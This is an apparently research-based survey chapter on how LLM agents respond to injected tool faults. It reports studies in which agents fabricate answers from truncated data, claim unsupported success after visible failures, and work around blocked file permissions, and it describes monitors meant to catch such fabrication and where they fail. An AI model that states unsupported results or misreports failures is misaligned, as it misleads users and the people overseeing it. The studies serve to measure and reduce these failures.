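Annotators who studied failed Terminal-Bench attempts could count how often agents responded to a visible error, but logs rarely show how many wrong results had no visible sign of error. To find out, researchers use *fault injection*, breaking a tool on purpose at a known point in the task and recording what the agent does next.

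### A faulty calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as (2 + 3) × 5, each with a calculator's result in the prompt. When the correct answer was 25, the faulty calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no calculator.

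A short disclaimer helped. The researchers told the models that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked them to verify its output. The table gives accuracy with the faulty calculator when the models reasoned step by step:

| Model | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93% | 95% |

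In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject a result, and half of the results were correct. After a warning, the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, also rejected many of the correct results. The larger models caught most of the mistakes, even on problems they could not solve themselves.

### Four faults in multi-step tasks

An agent partway through a task has more to attend to than a single sum and often cannot recompute what a tool returns. Kraishan (2026, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*) therefore injected faults into 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a set of tests whose simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and vehicles run as ordinary programs. The median task had five user requests.

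Kraishan tested three pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The first model in each pair reasons at length before it acts. Each model did every task twice under each of five conditions (no fault and the four faults below). That makes 240 trials per model, and 480 more from a later test of a prompt brought the total to 1,920.

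| Fault | What the agent reads | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error message that the call timed out | Loud |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable | Loud |
| Renamed parameter | An error message that rejects an unknown argument | Loud |
| Corrupted value | A normal-looking result with the wrong content | Quiet |

The fault fired once, usually early, at a median of step 3. It changed a number by 20 to 60%, removed one item from a list, or replaced one field in a record. Only the returned value changed, so the simulated world was in the same state as after a successful call. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never fired, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool.

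Most earlier tests recorded only whether the agent succeeded. Kraishan measured four things separately:

- *Noticing*: the agent treated the result as a problem. A language model judged this from the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault.
- *Replanning*: the agent's next action used a different tool or different arguments.
- *Recovery*: the simulated world ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.
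- *Repetition*: the agent called the same tool at least three times in a row after the fault.

The measure of noticing doesn't count an agent that registers a problem but writes nothing about it. The judge also makes mistakes. Its labels matched a person's in 86% of the 92 trials both coded (kappa 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kraishan first tried to keep a separate count of agents that saw an anomaly and explained it away, but the judge and the person disagreed too often about which cases those were.

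### Errors noticed and missed

| Condition | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| All loud faults | 936 | 91.3% |
| Corrupted value | 374 | 58.8% |
| No fault, call succeeded | 306 | 26.8% |

The three faults that return an error message call for different responses (retrying, finding another tool, rewriting the call), but agents noticed them almost equally often. To notice any of them, an agent only had to read the message. Agents noticed corrupted values less often, and timing can't explain the difference, because timeouts occurred at the same median step. Kraishan compares the pattern to people accepting wrong output from automated systems when nothing marks it as wrong.

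The 26.8% in the last row is a false-alarm rate, and it makes an agent's complaints much less informative. By the updating rule in the worked example, a complaint has a likelihood ratio of 58.8/26.8, or 2.2. If one tool result in 20 is corrupted, a complaint raises the probability of corruption only from 5% to about 10%. If the agent doesn't complain, the probability falls to about 3%.

How an agent can notice a corrupted value depends on the value. One of Kraishan's examples is a fuel level higher than the tank can hold. Suppose a car's tank holds 50 litres and contains 40. If the fault adds 50%, the agent reads 60 litres and can detect the error by comparing the reading with the tank's capacity. If the fault subtracts 50%, the agent reads 20 litres, which is possible. The agent could then catch the error only by comparing 20 with an earlier reading, minus the fuel used since, or by checking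 the level again. In this experiment a second call would have returned 40, because the fault occurred only once.

The capacity check can't catch a 60% increase if the tank is less than five-eighths full, because the inflated level is still possible. Kraishan's other examples need different comparisons. An agent can detect a missing list item by looking back at the longer list it read a moment earlier, and a wrong stock symbol by checking it against the company the user named, whereas it can detect a loud fault without any of this information.

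### Noticing, replanning and recovering

The reasoning models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment had no clear advantage, and neither did Kraishan's. The table gives the share of trials with a fault in which each model noticed, replanned and recovered, with the reasoning model first:

| Pair | Noticed | Replanned | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0%, 88.2% | 75.2%, 70.8% | 66.5%, 68.3% |
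| DeepSeek | 78.6%, 82.5% | 74.6%, 65.9% | 38.9%, 42.1% |
| Qwen3 | 67.5%, 84.0% | 92.6%, 74.8% | 44.2%, 46.6% |

Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. Kraishan suggests that extra deliberation helps a model find another course of action more than it helps the model check a value. The evidence for a general effect is thin, because only the Qwen3 pair differed reliably on both noticing and replanning, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that thinking made two Qwen models less likely to adopt wrong tool results. The next section examines the conflict between this finding and Kraishan's.

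The recovery figures need a baseline because agents behave differently from run to run. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a harmless fault would produce a recovery rate of about 63%. Timeouts (59.6%), renamed parameters (59.2%) and corrupted values (60.4%) came close to that, and only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. The baseline also varied from 84% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking to 42% for three other models, which makes small effects hard to detect.

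Corrupted values look almost harmless on this measure partly because it compares states of the simulated world. If an agent reads a corrupted value of 20 litres and reports it to the user, the car's state doesn't change, so the trial counts as a recovery even though the user has the wrong number.

Noticing a fault was only weakly tied to recovering from it. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they noticed the fault and 55.7% when they didn't, but this comparison is misleading because corrupted values were the hardest faults to notice and among the easiest to recover from. Among faults of the same type, noticing raised the odds of recovery by a factor of 1.5. Adjusting for the model as well reduced that factor to 1.29, enough to move a 56% chance of recovery to 62%. A difference of that size could be due to chance.

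After a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5 to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault, though they rarely repeated exactly the same call. Kraishan gives no comparable rate for fault-free trials, so it is unclear how much of this repetition the faults caused. A timeout or a corrupted value added about half a step on average, and a renamed parameter added nearly two.

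### ToolMaze

The small effect of quiet faults on recovery disappears in a test where later steps depend on the corrupted value. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced this test, ToolMaze, which has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks. Agents attempt each task without a fault and with four kinds of fault, which are either loud or quiet and either affect a single call or persist. For the quiet faults, a language model generated wrong results. It had to change the fields that later tools use, and common sense had to be enough to expose the error, as with a price of −$50 or a count of 10 next to an empty list.

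With a prompt that warned agents about faults, the nine models recovered from 81% of one-off loud faults and about 28% of one-off quiet ones. When the fault persisted, they recovered from 38% of loud faults and about 18% of quiet ones. The gap was smaller for persistent faults because agents were poor at working around a tool that stayed broken, even when the fault was loud.

Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size came with an 18-point gain in success on fault-free tasks but only a 5-point gain in recovery.

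ToolMaze doesn't measure noticing, so a low recovery rate could mean that the agent missed the fault or that it noticed the fault but found no way around it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) separated the two problems on 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults. Its software checked each tool result against patterns from fault-free runs and, when a result broke a pattern, attached a warning and a list of tools that might do the same job. The completion rate across four DeepSeek and Qwen models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a later test with the two DeepSeek models, the warning alone did no better than no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Agents could evidently learn that a value was wrong and still not know what to do next.

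### Why a warning helped in some experiments and not in others

Kraishan also tested adding one line to the prompt for the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models, telling the agent to check after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. The rate of noticing faults rose by 0.6 points without thinking and by 2.5 points with it, and neither change was statistically significant. For corrupted values alone, the rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Recovery, repetition and false alarms didn't change either.

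Kraishan attributes the contrast with the calculator to a difference in the tasks: Sun and colleagues asked models to judge a single output, while an agent has to notice an anomaly in the middle of a task. That may be part of the explanation, but Sun and colleagues' second experiment suggests it is not all of it. They showed two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, an image from a simulated home and asked whether to accept the output of a robot's action planner or object detector. This was also a single judgement on request, but when the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer changed their scores by no more than two points in either direction.

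A better explanation is that a warning helps when the agent can check the result. An agent that doubts a calculator can redo the sum, but one that doubts a fuel reading of 20 litres needs an earlier reading or a second call to check it. The two prompts also differed. The disclaimer told the models that the tool could be wrong, whereas Kraishan's line only asked the agent to compare the result with what it expected, which is little help to an agent without a firm expectation.

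*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested an extreme case. Agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. Some faults made the service ignore a condition and return the same well-formed count, which was too high, every time. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs, and in 73.3% when the prompt urged caution.

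In an invented example, 120 of 400 samples come from livers, and 45 of those come from women. The agent queries for liver samples from women, but the service ignores the second condition and returns 120. The number looks plausible, and repeating the query gives the same answer. Two more queries would expose the error, one for liver samples that don't come from women and one for all liver samples. On a working service, the first two counts add up to the third, since 45 + 75 = 120. On the faulty one, all three counts are 120, so they don't add up. Dip and colleagues had software run this check automatically because agents seldom run it on their own.

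ToolMaze lies at the other end, since its designers made the quiet faults easy to see. Its failure-aware prompt asked agents to consider whether values were reasonable and told them to stop and report if a step proved impossible. The table shows success rates for three of the models:

| Model | Prompt | No fault | One-off loud fault | One-off quiet fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 71% | 60% | 7% |
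| | Failure-aware | 69% | 65% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 77% | 49% | 6% |
| | Failure-aware | 76% | 76% | 28% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Standard | 57% | 37% | 10% |
| | Failure-aware | 56% | 44% | 9% |

The prompt helped the two strong models a lot but didn't help MiniMax-M2.7 on quiet faults, so visible evidence is not enough for every model. Visible evidence also can't be the only reason for the gains, because it was just as visible under the standard prompt. That prompt required agents to complete every sub-task and take every fact from a tool, which may have encouraged them to keep using a value that made no sense.

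### Tests on stronger models

Kraishan tested only models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even then. Nobody seems to have measured noticing, replanning and recovery separately in the strongest current agents. Several newer experiments do test whether stronger models pass on wrong results, which is the outcome that matters most to users.

Yang and colleagues replaced the relevant fact in web search results with a plausible wrong one. Across 14 models, agents used the wrong fact in 68% of their answers. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in roughly half of their answers. Even on questions that these four models could answer correctly without a search, they used the wrong fact 33 to 40% of the time.

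The researchers also ran a modern version of the calculator test, in which a program computed the answer to an arithmetic problem and they altered its output. When the altered answer was off by at most a factor of two, Gemini 3.7 Flash used it in 8% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 49%, although GPT-5.4 mini solved 93% of the problems without the tool. Telling the models to verify results reduced these errors for all three kinds of tool in the study. This fits the explanation above, since the models could often work out or recall the answer themselves.

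Greater ability does not by itself make an agent more suspicious of its tools. In Dip and colleagues' catalogue test, the three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in 70.2% of faulty runs, barely better than the open-weight models' 74.0%. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents used a trained prediction tool that sometimes made mistakes, and those with stronger underlying models followed it more completely. When a tool cuts data short without reporting an error, agents may also invent an answer to fill the gap, as *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found.

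Dip and colleagues also found that the open-weight models' stated confidence fell to 0.43 when the software attached a warning that a count had failed its check, compared with 1.00 in runs without a fault. The models still gave a wrong count in 70.1% of faulty runs, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate of wrong counts fell to 18.2% on average, ranging from 0% for the best model to 59% for the worst.

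## Truncated data and invented answers

An agent that doesn't notice a tool result is wrong can base its final answer on it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford measured how often this happens by breaking one tool partway through tasks whose answers they already knew. They worried most about *fabrication*, where the agent states as fact a specific result that the evidence does not support.

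Their 30 tasks each required a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task. The agents worked with real files, small databases and a local web server, and also had a calculator and a restricted command line. Every task could still be solved correctly without the broken tool.

The researchers used nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six persisted however often the agent retried: refused permission, a missing login, a missing file, a script that stops with an error, garbled output and partial data. The partial-data fault removed rows from a table or rescaled the numbers in a web response.

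The four agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of which is among the strongest current models. Each agent attempted every combination of task and compatible fault three times, for 525 runs per agent and 2,100 in total.

Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and sorted the runs into three outcomes: correct, fabricated, and *honest failure*, in which the agent reports that it could not get the data. Honest failure also includes runs that ended without an answer, so the category slightly overstates the agents' honesty. The researchers first tried sorting runs by behaviour, such as retry loops or drifting off the task, but two models that sorted the same runs agreed on only 67% of them, compared with 94% when they used the three outcomes.

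### A total from half of the rows

In one run, the agent had to add up revenue, and the broken tool returned only half of the rows. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750. With invented rows that fit those two totals, the data might look like this:

| Rows | Revenue | Sum | Returned to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $9,500, $7,250, $8,000, $7,250 | $32,000 | Yes |
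| 5 to 8 | $4,000, $5,250, $3,500, $4,000 | $16,750 | No |

The agent used real numbers and did the arithmetic correctly, but it had no evidence for saying "across all rows". Reading the data again would return the same four rows, because the fault persists. Counting the rows with a different tool could show that there are eight, and the agent could then look for another way to read the rest.

### Outcomes by model and by fault

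| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but invented answers more than three times as often. When Haiku did not find the right answer, it made up an answer about half the time, compared with about a sixth of the time for DeepSeek. An agent's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it will invent an answer when it fails.

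The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
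| File or record not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data was the fault most likely to cause fabrication in all four agents. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the problem, because it includes runs in which the agent never received damaged data. The fault fired in 307 of 324 runs, but in 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If nearly all of the roughly 124 fabrications came from the 223 runs with damaged data, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

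The rates for the other faults, 6 to 16%, are harder to interpret because Kaynar and colleagues give no fabrication rate for the runs without a fault, though they ran every task that way too. Some of the fabrications may therefore be ordinary mistakes. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the choice of model explained 3.8%. The task, chance and other factors explained the rest.

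Agents that were refused permission rarely reached a correct answer because the researchers had blocked them from changing file permissions. When the researchers removed the block, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Outside a test, a file's owner may have locked it on purpose, in which case it may be better for the agent to report that it failed than to work around the lock.

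### Changing only what the tool returns

Different faults hit different tools, so the comparison above could reflect the tasks rather than the returned content. The researchers therefore broke the same call in 27 tasks and varied only its result:

| Result of the broken call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
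| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The message that data was missing cut fabrication by 19 points and raised correct answers by almost as much, while the rate of honest failure barely changed. Agents that knew the data was missing apparently found it elsewhere. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with the message, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

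Records of coding agents also suggest that agents respond well to truncation when they are notified of it. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 56,164 tool results, 518 of which carried a truncation notice. When the notice included advice, such as how to narrow the search, the agent's next action narrowed the query 76.9% of the time. Without advice, this happened 44.0% of the time, although only 50 notices lacked advice.

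### Agents that retried

One might expect agents to invent answers after several failed retries, as they run out of steps. The runs with persistent faults show the opposite pattern:

| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

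This does not mean retrying prevents fabrication. The table counts only retries of calls that visibly failed, and a truncated read looks like a success, so most runs with partial data fall in the top row whatever the agent does. For refused permissions and missing logins, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. So the kind of fault seems to explain much of the pattern.

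When data was partial or garbled, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often the agent repeated the call that returned it. In 554 of 609 runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. They call this *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data without retrying or flagging a problem and builds its answer on it. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps, and in this experiment a repeat would only have returned the same damaged data.

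Trying again can help when the fault is temporary. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of data-analysis tools but left the source tables intact. Agents running on GPT-5.4 mini solved 92 to 99% of 118 tasks when the tools returned correct results, and altering the results lowered that rate by 26 to 39 percentage points. A second, separate attempt helped when only the first result was wrong. When later results could also be wrong, some agents checked the data and still adopted the wrong answer.

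### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second and stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) combined with ordinary software. Once an error appears in a run, the model reads the record after every step and can send the agent up to five corrections, such as telling it to stop retrying a refused login and find another source. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor checks it in four stages:

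1. **Are the stated values in the tool outputs?** Software picks out the main values in the answer and searches the outputs for them. It rejects the answer if none of them appears.
2. **Does the answer state a value at all?** If not, the software asks the agent to restate its result and checks again.
3. **Can the total be recomputed?** For sums, averages and counts, software repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This check runs before a rejection at stage 1, because an agent that adds numbers in its head can be right even if the total is in no tool output.
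4. **Has the question drifted?** A language model checks the remaining answers for one fault only, which is answering a materially different question.

Each rejection includes a correction, and the agent may revise its answer once. The researchers moved most of the checking into software because an earlier version, which used a language model to judge whether answers were fabricated, did badly. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

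| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated, partial data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 38.3% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without stage 4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 40.7% |

The two Llama agents gained most. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for the smaller model and from 33% to 55% for the larger one. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points. Stage 3 caused some of the wrong rejections because it misread tasks that required a derived value, such as a total converted into another unit.

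The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the step-by-step corrections from those of the final checks. Since the supervising model was stronger than all four agents, some of the gain may come from its advice. Monitoring also used a lot of compute, averaging 6.4 monitor calls per run against the agent's 11 steps.

The monitor barely helped with partial data and never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. The $32,000 answer shows why. No error appears in the run, so the step-by-step supervision never starts. If the agent used the calculator, 32,000 is in a tool output and stage 1 accepts it. Stage 3 adds up the four retrieved rows and also gets 32,000. Stage 4 accepts the answer because it addresses the question. Stages 1 and 3 compare the answer only with the data the agent received, so they can't detect that rows are missing.

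A language model checking the same record has the same problem. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. Its search tool returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even when 4,772 matched. Jeffries showed three language models false answers and asked whether the tool output supported them. For three kinds of omission, including hidden result limits, the models accepted the false answer in all 90 judgements. When the output disclosed the missing information, they rejected it in all 90.

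The same change helped the agents that wrote the answers. When the tool's result limits were hidden, 62% of answers made claims that the evidence could not support, compared with none when the tool gave the full count. The improved tool outputs also included some instructions on how to treat the information, so disclosure alone may not explain the effect.

The question the checker is asked also matters. Jeffries collected 46 false answers that agents had written and gave each to two models. When the models had only the tool output and were asked whether the answer was correct, they accepted it in 98% of judgements. When they also had the missing facts but were asked whether the answer was supported, they still accepted it in 61%. They rejected every answer only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct.

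### Telling the agent to be honest

A simpler remedy is to add an instruction to the agent's prompt. Kaynar and colleagues told the agents to report when data was unavailable and never to invent a value they had not obtained from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and the share of correct answers barely changed, at 44.9% compared with 45.6%.

The improvement came mostly from faults that return an error message. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% for refused permissions and from 13% to 7% for missing logins, but went from 38% to 40% for partial data. An agent that adds up four genuine rows has obtained every number from a tool, so it can follow the instruction and still give the wrong total because other rows are missing.

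More structured instructions have worked better for failures that the agent can see. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. The models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of responses. An instruction to be open about the failure cut this to 9.3%, and requiring a report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action cut it to 0.8%. Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 34.0% to 3.0% and then to zero, so at least one recent model misreports visible failures without such instructions.

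Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, got a similar result from a single line. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash mark each retrieval as OK or FAILED before answering, and the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. When results were truncated, the share was only 3.5% even without the line, because the cut always removed the one value the user had asked for and left a visible gap. But in the revenue example, the agent has a plausible set of rows, so it would probably mark the retrieval as OK.

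Neither test included tools that worked, so neither shows how often these instructions would make an agent reject a good result.

### Whether written reasoning helps

The agents in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When the researchers removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with increases for every model and every fault. The share of correct answers stayed at 45.5%. Written reasoning therefore led more agents to admit that they had failed, but it didn't help them find the right answer.

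Kraishan's reasoning models, by contrast, noticed fewer faults than related models with less reasoning. Three other studies also compared models with more and less reasoning. Yang and colleagues' study, described in the last section, tested models with wrong tool results. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is about how models judge sources, and *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) is about requests that need a tool the model doesn't have.

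| Study | What the comparison varied | What it measured | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Short written reasoning before each action, present or absent | Invented final answers | 8.3 points fewer |
| Kraishan | A reasoning model or its sibling | Whether the agent's next words treated the result as a problem | 9.3 points less often |
| Yang and colleagues | Thinking on or off in two Qwen models | Use of wrong tool results | Less use |
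| *Trust, but Don't Verify* | Thinking on or off in three Claude models and one Qwen model | Telling impossible statistics from valid ones | No improvement |
| Yin and colleagues | Thinking on or off in two Qwen models | Use of invented or irrelevant tools | More use, by 1 to 21 points |

The two main results can both be true because the experiments varied reasoning over different ranges. Kaynar and colleagues compared agents that wrote no reasoning with agents that wrote a little. Kraishan told all his agents to work step by step and gave the reasoning models up to 2,048 extra tokens for thinking. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested in both experiments, fabricated more when it could not write any reasoning and noticed fewer faults when it had extended thinking. A short comment on a result may be enough to catch some bad data, while longer thinking may go mostly into planning the next action,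 since Kraishan's reasoning models did change their next action more often.

The studies also measured different things. An agent can avoid a false answer without commenting on the fault, for example by taking another route to the data. A reasoning model may also work out privately that a value is wrong, which Kraishan's measure would miss. Kaynar and colleagues infer that reasoning helps agents catch faulty data, but they measured final answers, not whether agents noticed the fault. Reasoning made no clear difference to recovery in either study.

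The Qwen results are harder to reconcile. Thinking made Yang and colleagues' models less likely to use a wrong result, but Kraishan's thinking Qwen model noticed faults 16.6 percentage points less often than the non-thinking version. This may be because Yang and colleagues' models could often check a result without a tool, while Kraishan's agents often could not. Kraishan's other two pairs add little evidence, since the Claude difference is no longer significant when all the fault trials are analyzed and the DeepSeek difference was never significant.

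Written reasoning also reduced fabrication on partial data, but not enough to solve the problem. Agents invented an answer in 52% of these runs without written reasoning and in 38% with it.

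## Training a step-by-step estimate of success

Most of the agents described so far gave poor estimates when researchers asked for them. Developers can instead train a *step-level estimator* on past attempts with known outcomes. It scores how likely each step of an unfinished attempt is to lead to success. The estimator can be a separate model, or the agent itself can learn to give better estimates. A short formula that uses the agent's token probabilities takes less computation, but in its published form it only rates finished attempts.

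### A separate scorer for each action

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to rate each action an agent takes. Researchers first built such models, called process reward models, for mathematical reasoning, where a step is usually right or wrong. An agent's actions are harder to grade, because an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can go back a page and lose almost nothing. AgentPRM therefore rates an action by its effect on the chance of success, using two quantities.

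*Promise* is the chance that the attempt will succeed, given the history *h* so far and the action *a* that the agent has just chosen:

Q(*h*, *a*) = P(success | *h*, *a*, and the agent continues with its policy).

*Progress* is how much the action improves on what the agent would do on average from the same point:

A(*h*, *a*) = Q(*h*, *a*) − V(*h*),

where V(*h*) is the running confidence before the action. Xi and colleagues assume that the same action always gets the same response from the environment. Nothing can then change the chance of success between one action and the next choice, so V(*h*) equals the promise of the previous action, and progress is the promise of this action minus the promise of the last one.

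This assumption, like UProp's similar one, fails for tools that sometimes time out. A timeout lowers the chance of success after the agent has chosen its action, and this method would attribute the drop to the agent's next action.

### Training targets for a four-step attempt

The scorer needs a training target computed from how attempts end, because nobody can observe the promise of an action. Xi and colleagues use *temporal differences*. In this method, an estimate should agree with the one made a step later, when more is known, so the difference between them can serve as an error signal.

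Take an agent that has to post a comment on a website, a task that Xi and colleagues use to explain why detours matter. The agent must leave the page to log in before it can post. Suppose an untrained scorer starts at 50% and mistakes the detour for a setback:

| Step | Action | Scorer's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the page | 60% | +10 points |
| 2 | Leaves for the login page | 40% | −20 points |
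| 3 | Logs in and returns | 70% | +30 points |
| 4 | Posts the comment | Success (100%) | +30 points |

At step 4 the outcome replaces the estimate, since counting both would count the result twice.

*Generalised advantage estimation* then credits each step with its own difference plus a shrinking share of the later ones:

Â₁ = δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + λ³δ₄,

where δ is the difference at each step and λ is 0.95 in the paper. (The full formula also discounts later estimates, which this example leaves out.) Working backwards, the credit is 0.30 for step 4, 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.585 for step 3, 0.356 for step 2 and 0.438 for step 1. The promise target for a step is its credit plus the estimate from the step before. For step 2 that is 0.356 + 0.60 = 0.956.

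| Step | Current estimate | Target if the attempt succeeds | Target if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93.8% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 40% | 95.6% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 70% | 98.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | | 100% | 0% |

The progress target is the difference between neighbouring promise targets. For the login step it is 95.6 − 93.8, or +1.8 points, compared with the scorer's −20. Training penalises squared errors in both promise and progress, so the scorer learns from this attempt that going to the login page did no harm.

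Rearranging the formulas gives a simpler rule for every step before the last:

target for this step = 0.05 × current estimate for this step + 0.95 × target for the next step.

A single attempt therefore pushes the estimates almost to 100% or 0%. The probability comes from averaging over many attempts. If 16 attempts share the same first step and the same estimates, and ten succeed, the average target for that step is 62%, close to the actual success rate of 62.5%.

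Under this rule, the outcome's weight in the first step's target shrinks by 5% with every later step, to 77% in a six-step attempt, 38% in a 20-step attempt and less than 0.01% in a 200-step attempt. On a 200-step task, the effect of a failure would reach the early estimates only through many rounds of training, each moving it a little further back. A larger λ would speed this up but make the targets noisier.

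### The alternative of sampling many continuations

The older way to label a step is to stop a recorded attempt there, let the agent continue many times, and see how the continuations end. Xi and colleagues compared their method with a version that runs 16 continuations per step and labels the step 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. This label shows whether success is still possible, not how likely it is. If the agent has a 10% chance of success from some step, at least one of 16 continuations succeeds 81% of the time. A scorer trained on such labels would be far too optimistic to serve as a running confidence, although it might still rank actions well.

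Sampling also used 1.9 times as many tokens as temporal differences on a shopping task, 2.8 times as many on a navigation game and 1.5 times as many on maths problems, and the scorers it produced guided the agent slightly less well. The difference in tokens should grow with the length of the task. Running 16 continuations from every step of a 200-step attempt takes about 318,000 steps, compared with 3,200 for 16 ordinary attempts. Each continuation also needs a restored copy of the situation, which many real tasks don't allow.

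### What the scorer added

The tests used three simulated environments. WebShop is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products, BabyAI is a grid world where the agent moves objects and opens doors, and in TextCraft the agent crafts items using Minecraft recipes. Attempts were limited to six rounds in WebShop and 20 in the others.

The scorer guided the agent's search. At every step the agent proposed eight next actions for each of eight partial attempts, and the scorer kept the best eight of the 64. The table compares AgentPRM with two simpler scorers for an agent based on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One learned only to judge whole attempts. The other learned to judge steps by promise alone, with each attempt's outcome as the label for all its steps. The first row gives the result for the better of two fine-tuned agents that didn't use search.

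| | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without a scorer | 48.0 | 67.4 | 36.0 |
| Whole-attempt scorer | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Promise-only scorer | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

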